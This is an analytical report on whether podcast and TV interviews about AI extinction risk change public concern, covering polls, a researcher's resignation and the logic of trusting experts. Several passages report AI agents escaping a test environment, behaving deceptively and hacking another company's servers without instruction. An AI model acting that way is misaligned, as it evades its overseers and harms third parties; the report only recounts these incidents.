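The July groups heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had said so. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced their warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the incident made catastrophe seem plausible in a way the executives' warnings had not.

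If that is right, a host who asks "Has anything like this ever happened?" may help a guest more than one who lists the guest's credentials. But Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two versions, and it also changed other parts of the script. For example, the August version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction. The July groups also supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the more persuasive story may not have been necessary to win support for those policies.

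Wilson's small pilot, *Effective AI Outreach*, also compared appeals to authority with other arguments. Each of 100 people read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and answered questions about it, which took about three minutes in total. One text reported that experts were concerned, and another told a story in which people gradually lose control of AI. Seventy-nine percent of participants said that reading had made them more concerned. The story scored highest, but the differences between the texts could be due to chance.

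The 79 percent figure means little. Wilson asked people whether the text had changed their concern, instead of measuring concern with and without it. The answer options included three degrees of "more concerned" but only one of "less concerned." Also, 20 of the 100 participants were Wilson's friends and relatives.

A larger experiment on messengers took place in China in April 2026. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) contains the raw answers of 635 adults, each assigned to receive information about AI risks from one of six sources, including scientists, AI companies, traditional media and popular science influencers. The survey measured how credible people found the information, how much they feared AI and how much they trusted science. The data could show whether people find an influencer's warning less credible than a scientist's, but not what happens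 when an influencer interviews a scientist, as on many podcasts.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some people in AI safety were trying to persuade the public that superintelligent AI could end civilization, partly by sponsoring social media content. The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat, had 5.8 million views on YouTube, but that count doesn't show whether viewers believed it or were already worried when they clicked. Nobody has measured the effects of such media well, and no randomized test of a podcast or documentary about AI risk appears to have been published.

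### The missing experiment

An experiment to fill this gap would use a single AI warning and randomly vary the host's attitude and the show's format. Researchers would film one expert giving the warning and answering a fixed set of objections. They would edit the same answers into nine versions, combining three kinds of host (warm, neutral and openly disbelieving) with three formats (a plain interview, a comedy show and a debate). In the debate, a second guest would raise the objections, and the host would show his attitude only in how he moderated. A tenth group would watch an interview on an unrelated topic.

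Every version would need the same objections and answers, so that any difference came from the host's manner or the format.

| Comparison | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Disbelieving or warm host against neutral host, in the same format | Whether the host's manner changes belief in the warning, or only opinions of the guest |
| Comedy show against plain interview, with the same kind of host | Whether comedy cheapens the warning for people who remember it equally well |
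| Debate against plain interview, with the same kind of host | Whether a second guest makes experts seem more divided |
| Any version against the unrelated interview | Whether the warning raised concern at all |

Viewers would estimate the probability of catastrophe, rate their concern and say which policies they support. They could also send a real message to a representative. A month later, they would take a seemingly unrelated survey and name the country's biggest problems before any question mentioned AI. This would measure how salient the issue was to them without prompting.

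Researchers need about 400 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a small difference of 0.2 standard deviations between them. If only 60 percent of viewers answered the later survey, a study with ten groups would need about 6,700 people at the start, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50 for a task designed to last an hour. At that rate, paying 6,700 people would cost about $110,000. Testing whether a host's attitude matters more on a comedy show than in a plain interview would take at least twice as many people.

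The study would need more than the one host and one guest used in most of Babad's experiments. Ideally, several podcasters would take part and let researchers recruit some of their regular listeners. Researchers could then compare those listeners with people who had never heard of the hosts, to see whether a familiar host's doubt does more damage.

Before assigning participants to a show, the researchers should also ask them which of the shows they would normally choose. A comedy version might be less persuasive than a plain interview on average, but more persuasive to people who would never watch a plain interview. The researchers would miss this if they looked only at the average for all participants.

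It would also help to have the guest make one serious factual error in some versions and the host question it in half of those. If the question lowered viewers' estimates only when the guest was wrong, it would have helped them judge the warning. If their estimates fell just as much when the guest was right, they would be reacting to the challenge itself.

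## Has public concern about AI risen because of interviews?

Concern about AI grew in the United States during 2026, and interviews probably contributed, but nobody knows by how much. The clearest rise came before the year's best-known interviews, during a period of AI incidents, faster progress and heavy news coverage. Hosts also invited guests to discuss the danger partly because it was already in the news. Little evidence so far shows that this concern has changed how people vote or whether they use AI.

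### How much concern has risen

The Existential Risk Observatory has tracked awareness of extinction risk from AI since December 2022. As in its tests of news items, it asks people to list three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years" and counts those who name AI, accepting "robots" and "computers" but not "technology." The latest figure comes from the Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk), which appears to date from August 2026.

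| Survey | Share who named AI | Average rise per month since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | |
| April 2023 | 12% | 1.25 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | 0.25 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | 0.45 points |
| About August 2026 | 34% | about 1.25 points |

Awareness has recently risen about as fast as it did just after ChatGPT's release. But each survey had 300 participants, so the true rise since December 2025 could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 17 points. The Observatory calls the method rough. Because some participants contradict themselves or don't take the questions seriously, it doesn't think the 34 percent figure means much alone, and it trusts the upward trend more.

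The question doesn't mention AI, so it tests whether AI comes to mind, but only after extinction has been mentioned. Readers of the Existential Risk Observatory's previous update pointed out two more limits. People may know about the warnings but think three other dangers are more likely, and people who name AI may think extinction from any cause is almost impossible. The Observatory replied that few people worry about three other extinction risks. It had also tried asking for probabilities, but many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, without seeing AI as an extinction risk.

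Americans have also become more negative about AI in general, judging by two poll questions that are not about extinction. In March 2026, 55 percent told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 percent in April 2025. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had cooled after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. Semafor reported that nearly four in ten people in Gallup's survey with Bentley University thought AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier.

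### Three polls that look like a trend

Three polls that do ask about extinction seem to show fear nearly tripling between June and the end of September. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the first. The London firm Public First ran the second for Politico, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports its results. The third is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

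| Dates in 2026 | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% said it is likely |
| 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% said at least moderate |
| Published 30 September | Americans | Concern about AI as a potential threat to human survival | 73% were concerned |

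A person who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent could honestly say in June that it is unlikely, in mid-September that the risk is moderate, and two weeks later that they are concerned. All three figures could therefore come from a public whose views had not changed. To show a rise in concern, pollsters would have to ask an identically worded question each time.

In the Politico poll, 17 percent chose "almost certain," 20 percent "significant" and 26 percent "moderate." Another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). The word "could" makes the "almost certain" answer hard to interpret, since people may be almost certain that AI could destroy humanity without expecting it to.

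The parties differ less on extinction than on AI in general. A Fox News poll from the spring found that 53 percent of Republicans had a favorable view of AI, while 61 percent of Democrats had an unfavorable one (Fox News, *Meta's $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce*). In the Politico poll, 70 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 60 percent of Donald Trump's. The two groups were equally likely to choose "almost certain."

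Harris and Trump voters were further apart on what to do. Harris voters preferred pausing AI development to continuing it by 58 to 28 percent, and Trump voters by only 44 to 40. Trump has dismissed the warnings, so this gap could widen as his supporters learn his position, as happened with the coronavirus. The gap had not widened on regulation by early 2026, when majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that the government had done too little.

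### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026, Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building an AI model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and racing toward AI that improves itself, and wrote that the people building it believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

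The next day, PBS News Hour (2026) reported that the post had more than 70 million views. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) put the figure at over 115 million. These counts include repeat views and views by people who scrolled past.

Little of what Coxon wrote was new. Gizmodo was "gobsmacked" by the reaction to what it called "not-at-all breaking news," and noted that Coxon said he wasn't revealing secrets. Fortune (2026) pointed out that several researchers, mostly at OpenAI, had resigned with similar warnings over the previous few years.

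One difference was that colleagues who still worked in the industry publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected statements from nine current and former insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Coxon. These replies made it hard to dismiss him as a lone disgruntled employee.

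Coxon had also left two months before he would have received his shares in Anthropic, so he had no stake in raising the company's value. Some people suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful. In the Politico poll, 26 percent thought AI leaders' warnings were marketing, while about half thought the leaders meant them. Coxon's loss of his shares may have protected him from that suspicion, though the poll didn't ask about him. The size of the response may also have been largely luck, since nobody can reliably predict which post will spread.

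Television coverage followed within a day. On 9 September, Coxon told CNN's Anderson Cooper that he was less afraid of current models than of AI that can "make itself more intelligent." The same day, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a 10 percent chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. Megyn Kelly's show covered the story on 10 September. *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026), on the show's website, mentions a remedy Coxon had raised, a temporary ban on more capable models if companies and governments can't agree to slow down.

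### Geoff Bennett and Jon Stewart

Coxon was interviewed in two very different settings, PBS and *The Daily Show*. Geoff Bennett, an anchor of the *PBS News Hour*, opened his 9 September program by telling viewers that concerns about AI had "erupted across the tech world" and that people were questioning whether AI companies were doing enough about safety. He then attributed the warning to Coxon without endorsing or disputing it, much as Clayman describes news interviewers doing.

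Bennett interviewed Coxon on 17 September. PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) introduces the conversation with OpenAI's announcement that it had found six new cases of "concerning or unexpected" behavior by its models. The announcement gave viewers a reason to take Coxon seriously that did not depend on Bennett's opinion.

On 5 October, Stewart asked Coxon when he had started to see the true danger of his work, according to Austin. The question presupposes that the danger is real, which "Why do you think it is dangerous?" would not. But Coxon gave a concrete answer, describing how AI agents from OpenAI had hacked the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, working together without anyone telling them to. Engagious's focus groups had found a similar account persuasive. Stewart and Coxon also debated the good and bad sides of the "utopia"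 that technology leaders promise.

Stewart's jokes earlier in the program supported the warning because they targeted people who resist regulation. In *Jon Stewart Exposes Donald Trump's Potentially World-Ending Grift*, Boyle (2026) reports that Stewart mocked an accord under which AI companies would largely police themselves. When Senator Ted Cruz said in a clip that he would rather have American killer robots than Chinese ones, Stewart suggested having no killer robots. He also asked, according to The A.V. Club, why the country couldn't just slow AI down, so viewers heard about a remedy as well as the threat.

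But Stewart's attack on Trump may have made the warning sound partisan to Republicans, many of whom already shared the concern. Bennett's approach avoids that risk but gives viewers less sense of how a person might react to the news. The interviewing experiments suggest that Stewart's shock would mainly influence people who regard him as an authority. No one appears to have measured how either interview affected its viewers, and the two audiences probably differed so much beforehand that a simple comparison would reveal little about the hosts.

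### Polls and broadcasts in order

Comparing dates can at least rule out some explanations. A broadcast can't have caused answers that people gave before it aired.

| Date in 2026 | Broadcast or event | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| About August | | Observatory finds 34% awareness |
| 31 August | PBS discusses AI agents "going rogue" | |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns | |
| 9–10 September | CNN, *Newsnight* and Megyn Kelly's show | |
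| About 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a slowdown | |
| 13–15 September | | Public First surveys adults for Politico |
| 17 September | Coxon on PBS | |
| 30 September | | Quinnipiac publishes its poll |
| 5 October | Coxon on *The Daily Show* | |
| 8 October | | AP-NORC publishes its poll |

Neither the PBS interview nor *The Daily Show* can explain the Politico results, because both came later. The CNN interview could have affected them, but so could the thread and Amodei's essay, which Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed. All of this happened within a week.

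*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) covers the last poll in the table, in which 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow. The Associated Press reported these results only three days after Stewart's interview, so they are weak evidence of its effect.

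The Observatory's 34 percent figure probably predates Coxon's resignation. Its author suspects that faster AI progress and a widely covered "rogue AI summer" raised awareness. That is a personal impression, but the dates fit. According to PBS News Hour's *AI agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* (2026), by the end of August hundreds of OpenAI's agents had violated their restrictions and hacked another company, and Anthropic and Meta had reported similar events.

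PBS covered those incidents by interviewing Gary Marcus, one of the academics whose television interviews the Observatory had tested in 2023. Many people learn about an incident from an interview, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. If Marcus had been unavailable, the program could have found another guest or run an ordinary report. It is therefore more useful to compare an interview with the coverage that would have replaced it, and the difference in their effects is probably much smaller than the effect of the news itself.

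By a rough calculation, interviews would have needed at least 56 million different viewers to cause the rise alone. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so if the Observatory's surveys represented all of them, a 10-point rise would mean that about 27 million more people now think of AI when someone asks about extinction. In the 2023 tests of television interviews, 48 percent of viewers named AI for the first time or ranked it higher immediately afterward. The estimate of 56 million assumes that all of these viewers were new to the idea and that none later forgot it. That audience is equivalent to about five episodes of Joe Rogan's podcast, at 11 million listeners each, with no listener in common. Many interviews together could conceivably have reached enough people, but no single late-night appearance could have.

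Earlier long interviews don't show whether interviews raised public concern either. The podcaster Lex Fridman released a conversation of more than three hours with Yudkowsky at the end of March 2023, just before the Observatory's April survey. But OpenAI had also released GPT-4 in March, and thousands of people had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Roman Yampolskiy appeared on Fridman's podcast in 2024 and on Rogan's in 2025. In October 2025, Stewart spoke with Hinton on his own podcast, in an episode that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed under the title "AI: What Could Go Wrong?"

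Those three interviews fell between the surveys of April 2024 and December 2025, when awareness rose by less than half a point a month on average. One might expect a faster rise if long interviews were the main cause. This is weak evidence that they were not, since there were no surveys in between and the whole increase could have come in the last few months.

Concern can also lead to interviews. Stewart had interviewed Hinton a year before he met Coxon. He also devoted part of a September program to Trump and AI, which AV Club covered in *Jon Stewart has a terrifying theory about Trump's AI obsession* (2026). Coxon appeared on television only after millions of people had seen his post. Public interest partly led to his bookings, so comparing the number of such interviews with poll results would exaggerate the interviews' influence.

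Some people first heard the warning outside interviews. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother, Molly Kinder, who was walking home from her children's school when she saw posts by AI insiders about human extinction and stopped in her tracks. A later interview might have explained the argument to her or kept her worried, but the posts had already alarmed her.

Pollsters could learn more from a survey already under way when a warning broke. If a survey had run from 4 to 12 September, researchers could have compared people who answered before Coxon's post with similar people who answered after it. Repeated surveys would help too. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the same core questions to about 1,300 people in February and March and again in June and July. Another round in the autumn could show whether attitudes changed after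 the summer, though it couldn't separate the effect of the interviews from that of the events they discussed.

On current evidence, AI's progress and the summer's incidents are more likely than interviews to have caused the rise in concern up to August. The September and October interviews probably spread and prolonged existing concern.

### Friendly hosts for the other side

Skeptics of AI catastrophe also get long, friendly interviews. In a 2018 interview with Fridman, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argued that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with a desire for power. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, has disputed predictions of superintelligence on his own podcast, *Deep Questions*. Old episodes remain available for years, so someone could hear Pinker's argument today without hearing about the AI agents that have since hacked a company on their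 own.

People choose which of these shows to hear. The 22 percent who see little or no risk, and the 26 percent who think the warnings are marketing, may well prefer a show that agrees with them. Suppose the audience of a podcast about AI danger puts the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent on average, and the audience of a skeptical podcast puts it at 6 percent. If the two audiences started at 27 and 8 percent, 19 points of that 24-point gap existed before they listened, so the shows didn't cause that part of it.

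These figures are invented, but the problem applies to any survey that compares listeners with nonlisteners. Self-selection also limits how much a show can change opinions, because people who already agree with a guest are less likely to change their minds. A skeptical guest may have more effect on a general-interest program like Fridman's, where some listeners came for other subjects and have no settled view.

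### Has fear changed what people do?

In June 2026, few of the Americans who expected AI to cause human extinction treated it as a political priority. In a poll by The Argument, 27 percent of voters thought extinction was likely, but 25 percent thought so and did not rank AI among their top two issues, so only about 2 percent thought so and did. Six percent of all voters ranked AI in their top two, so most of that group were presumably worried about something else, such as jobs.

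Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives. The poll offers some support for this. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, except software engineering and manufacturing, which AI already affects most. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls didn't show how much the issue would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with him, worries that only a crisis will make AI a priority.

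The June figures are too old to show whether the events of September changed this. In later polls, people usually rate issues rather than rank them. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he worried most about self-driving trucks taking jobs, including his own.

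Support for a pause is also lower than concern about AI. In the Politico poll, 63 percent of adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 48 percent wanted to pause development. So at least 15 percent saw that risk but didn't choose a pause. Some of them may doubt that a pause would work, or fear that it would give China an advantage, which is Trump's stated reason for opposing one.

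Voters would find it hard to act on this fear even if it were their main concern. According to Ortutay and Sanders, few Americans think either party is better at handling AI, although 67 percent disapprove of Trump's performance on it. Data centers became a prominent issue in major races before the November 2026 elections, but people can oppose a data center because of their electricity bill, so a vote against one is poor evidence of concern about extinction.

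Evidence on AI use is weaker still. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 21 percent of people said AI affected their daily lives a lot and 17 percent said not at all. These figures had hardly changed since April 2025, although the share who expected more harm than good had risen by 11 points. The question about daily life is only a rough guide to use, because AI can affect people who don't choose to use it. Using a chatbot also doesn't prove that someone's fear is insincere, since a person who gives it up loses something useful and does almost nothing to reduce the risk.

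The strongest actions have come from insiders, who have more to give up. Coxon gave up his job and his shares. Drake Thomas, who still works at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1 percent better chance of survival, and Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do so once the company sells shares to the public. Hubinger also stayed, because he believes Anthropic is trying its best. Outsiders can't easily tell whether people stay at a company because they expect to reduce the danger from inside or because they want the money.

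## What should a listener infer from how an interview went?

How an interview went is usually weak evidence about whether the guest is right. A host's disbelief should lower a listener's confidence only as far as the host can tell sound warnings from unsound ones, and few hosts have shown that they can. The guest's arguments, record and motives are better evidence, but outsiders find them hard to judge, so some philosophers think listeners should rely on scientific institutions instead.

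### The novice and the rival experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a layperson can ever have good grounds for trusting one expert over another who disagrees. He compared the layperson to a juror who did not see the crime but can still find out whether each eyewitness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman proposed five sources of evidence that could serve as similar checks on experts.

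| Source of evidence | What an interview can supply |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments and their answers to each other | A lot, if the host raises the other side's objections |
| Agreement from other experts | Only what the host or guest reports |
| Other experts' opinion of this expert, including credentials | A short introduction listing degrees and jobs |
| Interests and biases | The guest's own account, if the host asks |
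| Track record | Past predictions, if somebody has checked them |

Listeners can rarely judge a technical argument directly, but they may notice when a virologist answers every objection and her critics don't answer hers. Goldman considers this a sign of greater expertise, though not proof.

An interview with one guest allows only half of this comparison, because the critics aren't there to answer. Kestin's questions at Harvard let the audience hear how Soares handled objections, but not how the colleagues who supplied them would have responded. If a host only smirks, the audience doesn't hear the guest answer any objections.

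Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of whether to trust them. Few people today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether there is one. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't. Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, so a host would have to ask about smaller predictions, such as what the guest expected AI to be able to do by now. If those predictions were right, they would show that the guest understands how AI is progressing, but the case that AI will be catastrophic depends on more than that.

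### Calm answers and media training

Goldman gives much less weight to quick, smooth answers as a sign of mastery, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's point that demeanor is an especially poor guide when people will pay a lot for a good one. Media training is an example. A company spokesperson who has rehearsed the 20 most likely questions will probably seem calmer than a scientist on television for the first time, whichever of them is right.

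The philosopher Neil Levy is more pessimistic in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024). He expects well-prepared debaters to outperform real experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. On this view, even the virologist's success in answering every objection may show only that she has practiced.

Listeners are also bad at judging from a guest's manner whether the guest is honest. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) reviews research showing that even trained observers have difficulty detecting lies from behavior, including lies told by three-year-olds. It also describes an experiment in which people rated the trustworthiness of faces in photographs. Those who saw a face for a tenth of a second gave similar ratings to those who had unlimited time (a correlation of 0.73). Many viewers may therefore form an opinion of a guest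 before the guest speaks.

A guest's fluency is better evidence that they prepared than that they are right, though someone who cannot answer basic questions about their own field is probably not an expert in it. Reading a transcript may help, because it is easier to see whether an answer addressed the question without the guest's voice and face.

### How people guard against being misled

Sperber and colleagues use the term "epistemic vigilance" for the mental mechanisms people use to avoid being misinformed. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust strangers not to bump into them but still pay some attention to where everyone is going.

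This vigilance is partly about the speaker, who must be both competent and benevolent to be worth believing, and partly about whether the message fits what the listener already believes. If you think Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you he is 22, you have to doubt either Lucy or your belief about Gil's job, because medical training takes many years.

A warning of an unprecedented catastrophe will often conflict with what listeners believe, because nothing like it has happened to them. This is poor evidence against the warning, since a true warning would conflict with their beliefs just as much. Listeners must either doubt the guest or accept that the future may be very unlike the past, and a host's scoffing plausibly makes it easier to doubt the guest.

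Sperber and colleagues also argue that people reason best with those who disagree with them. People easily find arguments for their own view and look harder for flaws in other people's, so disagreement exposes weaknesses on both sides. When everyone shares a view, discussion can push them toward a more extreme version of it. This is a good reason to want a host who doubts the guest and explains why, but it doesn't show that the doubt itself is evidence against the guest.

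### What a likelihood ratio is

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. A smoke alarm that sounds on 90 percent of nights with a fire and 3 percent of nights without one has a ratio of 30, so its owner should take it seriously. If it also sounded on 90 percent of nights without a fire, the ratio would be 1 and the alarm would be useless. A ratio below 1 is evidence against the claim.

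Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that some danger is serious enough to act on. (A danger can be serious enough to act on even if the catastrophe is unlikely.) Of 1,000 such dangers, 100 would be serious and 900 would not. Suppose also that experts warn about 60 percent of the serious dangers and 20 percent of the others, so that a warning is three times as likely when the danger is serious (a likelihood ratio of 3). They would then issue 60 warnings about serious dangers and 180 about the others. Since 60 of the 240 warnings, or 25 percent, are about serious dangers, hearing a warning should raise the listener's confidence from 10 to 25 percent.

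The same calculation is faster with odds. A 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a 25 percent chance.

A ratio of 3 may be too generous. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgments, and that experts are prone to much the same biases. A ratio of 1.5 would raise the listener's confidence only to about 14 percent. This objection applies most directly to forecasts, because an expert who reports something they saw, such as an AI system breaking out of a test environment, doesn't need to be good at predicting the future.

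### How much a scoff should count

Suppose the host is hard to impress and scoffs at 80 percent of sound warnings and 90 percent of unsound ones. He would scoff at 48 of the 60 sound warnings and 162 of the 180 unsound ones. About 23 percent of those 210 warnings are sound, so his scoffing should lower the listener's confidence only from 25 to 23 percent.

A listener who admires the host may give the scoff much more weight, as if the host scoffed at 90 percent of unsound warnings but only 30 percent of sound ones. The listener's confidence in the warning then falls back to 10 percent, where it was before the expert spoke.

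| Host's reaction | Chance of it if the warning is sound | Chance of it if the warning is unsound | Listener's confidence afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoff from a host who scoffs at nearly everything | 80% | 90% | 23% |
| The same scoff, as the admiring listener reads it | 30% | 90% | 10% |
| Scoff from a host who can't tell the difference at all | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| No scoff from the host who scoffs at nearly everything | 20% | 10% | 40% |

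A host's scoff is evidence against a warning only to the extent that he can tell sound warnings from unsound ones. How forcefully or how often he scoffs doesn't matter in itself. The last row shows that a habitual scoffer's silence can be stronger evidence than his scoffing, because it is rarer and, in this example, twice as likely when the warning is sound as when it is unsound. Likewise, a host's praise gives listeners no reason to believe a particular guest if he praises every guest.

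These rates are invented, and listeners almost never know the real ones. They could look at how the host treated earlier warnings that have since proved right or wrong. Hannity dismissed the coronavirus threat shortly before it became obvious, and Rogan was sympathetic to both Osterholm and Malone. Two or three cases can't establish a rate, but they are better evidence of a host's judgment than how likable he is. A host can also draw on specialists' judgment by asking them for objections beforehand, as Kestin did.

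Listeners also risk counting the same doubt twice. The host may scoff simply because human extinction sounds far-fetched. If the listener started at 10 percent for that reason, the scoff gives no new reason for doubt. It would if the host knew of a flaw that the listener had missed, but then he could name the flaw and the listener could consider it directly.

In practice people seem to give a host's manner more weight than this, as Babad's experiments suggest.

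### Guest lists and borrowed opinions

A show that books only alarmed guests, or only calm ones, would book the same kind of guest whether or not the danger was serious, so the booking is no evidence about the danger (its likelihood ratio is 1). Surveys of AI researchers are a much better guide to expert opinion than any guest list, and they show that researchers are divided.

Listeners can still learn from what the guests argue, and sometimes from who the guests are. If a producer looking for someone to dispute human-caused warming keeps booking people who have never studied the climate, the producer may have had trouble finding anyone better qualified.

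The value of agreement among guests depends on how they came to agree. If each guest's warning has a likelihood ratio of 3, one warning should raise a listener's confidence from 10 to 25 percent. If the guests reached their views independently, two warnings should raise it to 50 percent and ten to above 99.9 percent. If nine of the ten guests are repeating what the tenth told them, all ten warnings together should raise it only to 25 percent.

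Goldman proves this point using likelihood ratios. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Since they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, their agreement is no evidence that he is right, however many followers he has. The same is true of a follower who accepts 80 percent of the guru's true claims and 80 percent of his false ones. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector."

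A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first when he is right than when he is wrong. That could be because she did her own experiment or examined his reasoning closely enough to catch a mistake. Suppose she would agree with him 90 percent of the time when he is right and 60 percent when he is wrong. Her agreement is then 1.5 times as likely if he is right, so it should raise the listener's confidence in his claim from 25 to 33 percent.

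Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger responded to Coxon's resignation by saying Coxon was correct. Hubinger could have recognized a false description of the company and had professional reasons to correct it, so his agreement is good evidence about what happens there. It is weaker evidence that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, because the two men may have learned the same arguments from the same people.

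Critics go further and argue that many of these warnings have a common origin. *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), an article in the *Stanford Review*, a student publication, alleges that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, planned a campaign for a government-mandated slowdown in AI development. It describes a network of political committees, philanthropies, research organizations and advocacy groups. If the allegation is true, listeners should be wary of treating a burst of similar interviews as independent warnings. But people who reached the same conclusion separately might also coordinate their publicity, so a joint campaign wouldn't show that they had copied their beliefs from one another.

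Outsiders have trouble telling how independent experts are of one another. Levy points out that all scientists rely on other scientists. A biologist who has never studied evolutionary theory in depth still accepts it, partly on trust, and would doubt a result that contradicted it. Such trust is usually sensible, but climate contrarians call it groupthink. Levy thinks only someone who knows a field well can tell when its members defer to one another too much.

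### What the guest stands to gain

Sperber and colleagues imagine someone who trusts Joan's opinion of Japanese prints, but trusts it less when she is selling one. Goldman thinks information about such interests is among the easiest for a novice to get. He cites research finding that 38 percent of nonprofit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since the companies may have sponsored studies of better drugs. Even so, a study that doesn't reach an unfavorable conclusion is weaker evidence for a drug if its sponsor's studies almost never reach one.

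A motive makes a statement less informative, though not necessarily false, if the speaker would have said the same thing whether or not it was true. This applies to reassurance as well as to warnings. Grayson (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*, reports that Coxon, speaking at Stanford in November 2026, accused Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, of saying only "things that benefit their stock price."

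AI companies have mixed motives when they warn about their own products, because a warning may make a product seem powerful but can also invite regulation. Coxon suspects another motive, and told the Stanford audience that the companies pay "lip service" to slowing down so that worried employees won't leave. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, argue that the public should demand more than promises of economic growth from companies that warn of existential risks from their own technology.

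Soares profits if people are frightened enough to buy his book, but that is limited evidence of bad faith, because someone who sincerely believed that AI would kill everyone would probably write a book too. The same is true of fame, since a sincere person with an urgent warning also wants an audience. Hosts may still distort which warnings people hear, because they are more likely to book a guest who predicts extinction than one who puts the chance at 2 percent.

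Giving up money is better evidence of sincerity, because a person who didn't believe the warning would be much less likely to do it. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, although according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he still owned OpenAI shares. But the slowdown he wants could reduce the value of those shares, so it's unlikely that he was warning people to get rich.

A sincere warning can still be wrong, however, and people have made large sacrifices for false beliefs. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, accepts that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt," but he objects to the popular story that a programmer took a fresh look at his work and became alarmed. In Goertzel's account, Coxon feared AI before he joined either company and chose his moment to speak with the help of a network of allies.

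An employee's resignation in alarm gives listeners no new evidence of danger if he would have quit whatever he saw inside the company. If he arrived worried but would have changed his mind on finding good safeguards, his resignation is still evidence. An interviewer could ask him what he believed when he joined, what he saw that changed his confidence, and what would have persuaded him to stay.

### The case for trusting institutions instead

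Levy thinks that Goldman's tests are reasonable but can't help a novice who doesn't know whom to trust, because using them well takes expertise that the novice lacks. Philosophers say that experts are "trespassing" when they judge disputes outside their own field, where they are much less reliable. Levy sees no reason to think a podcast listener can settle an argument among epidemiologists if a physicist shouldn't.

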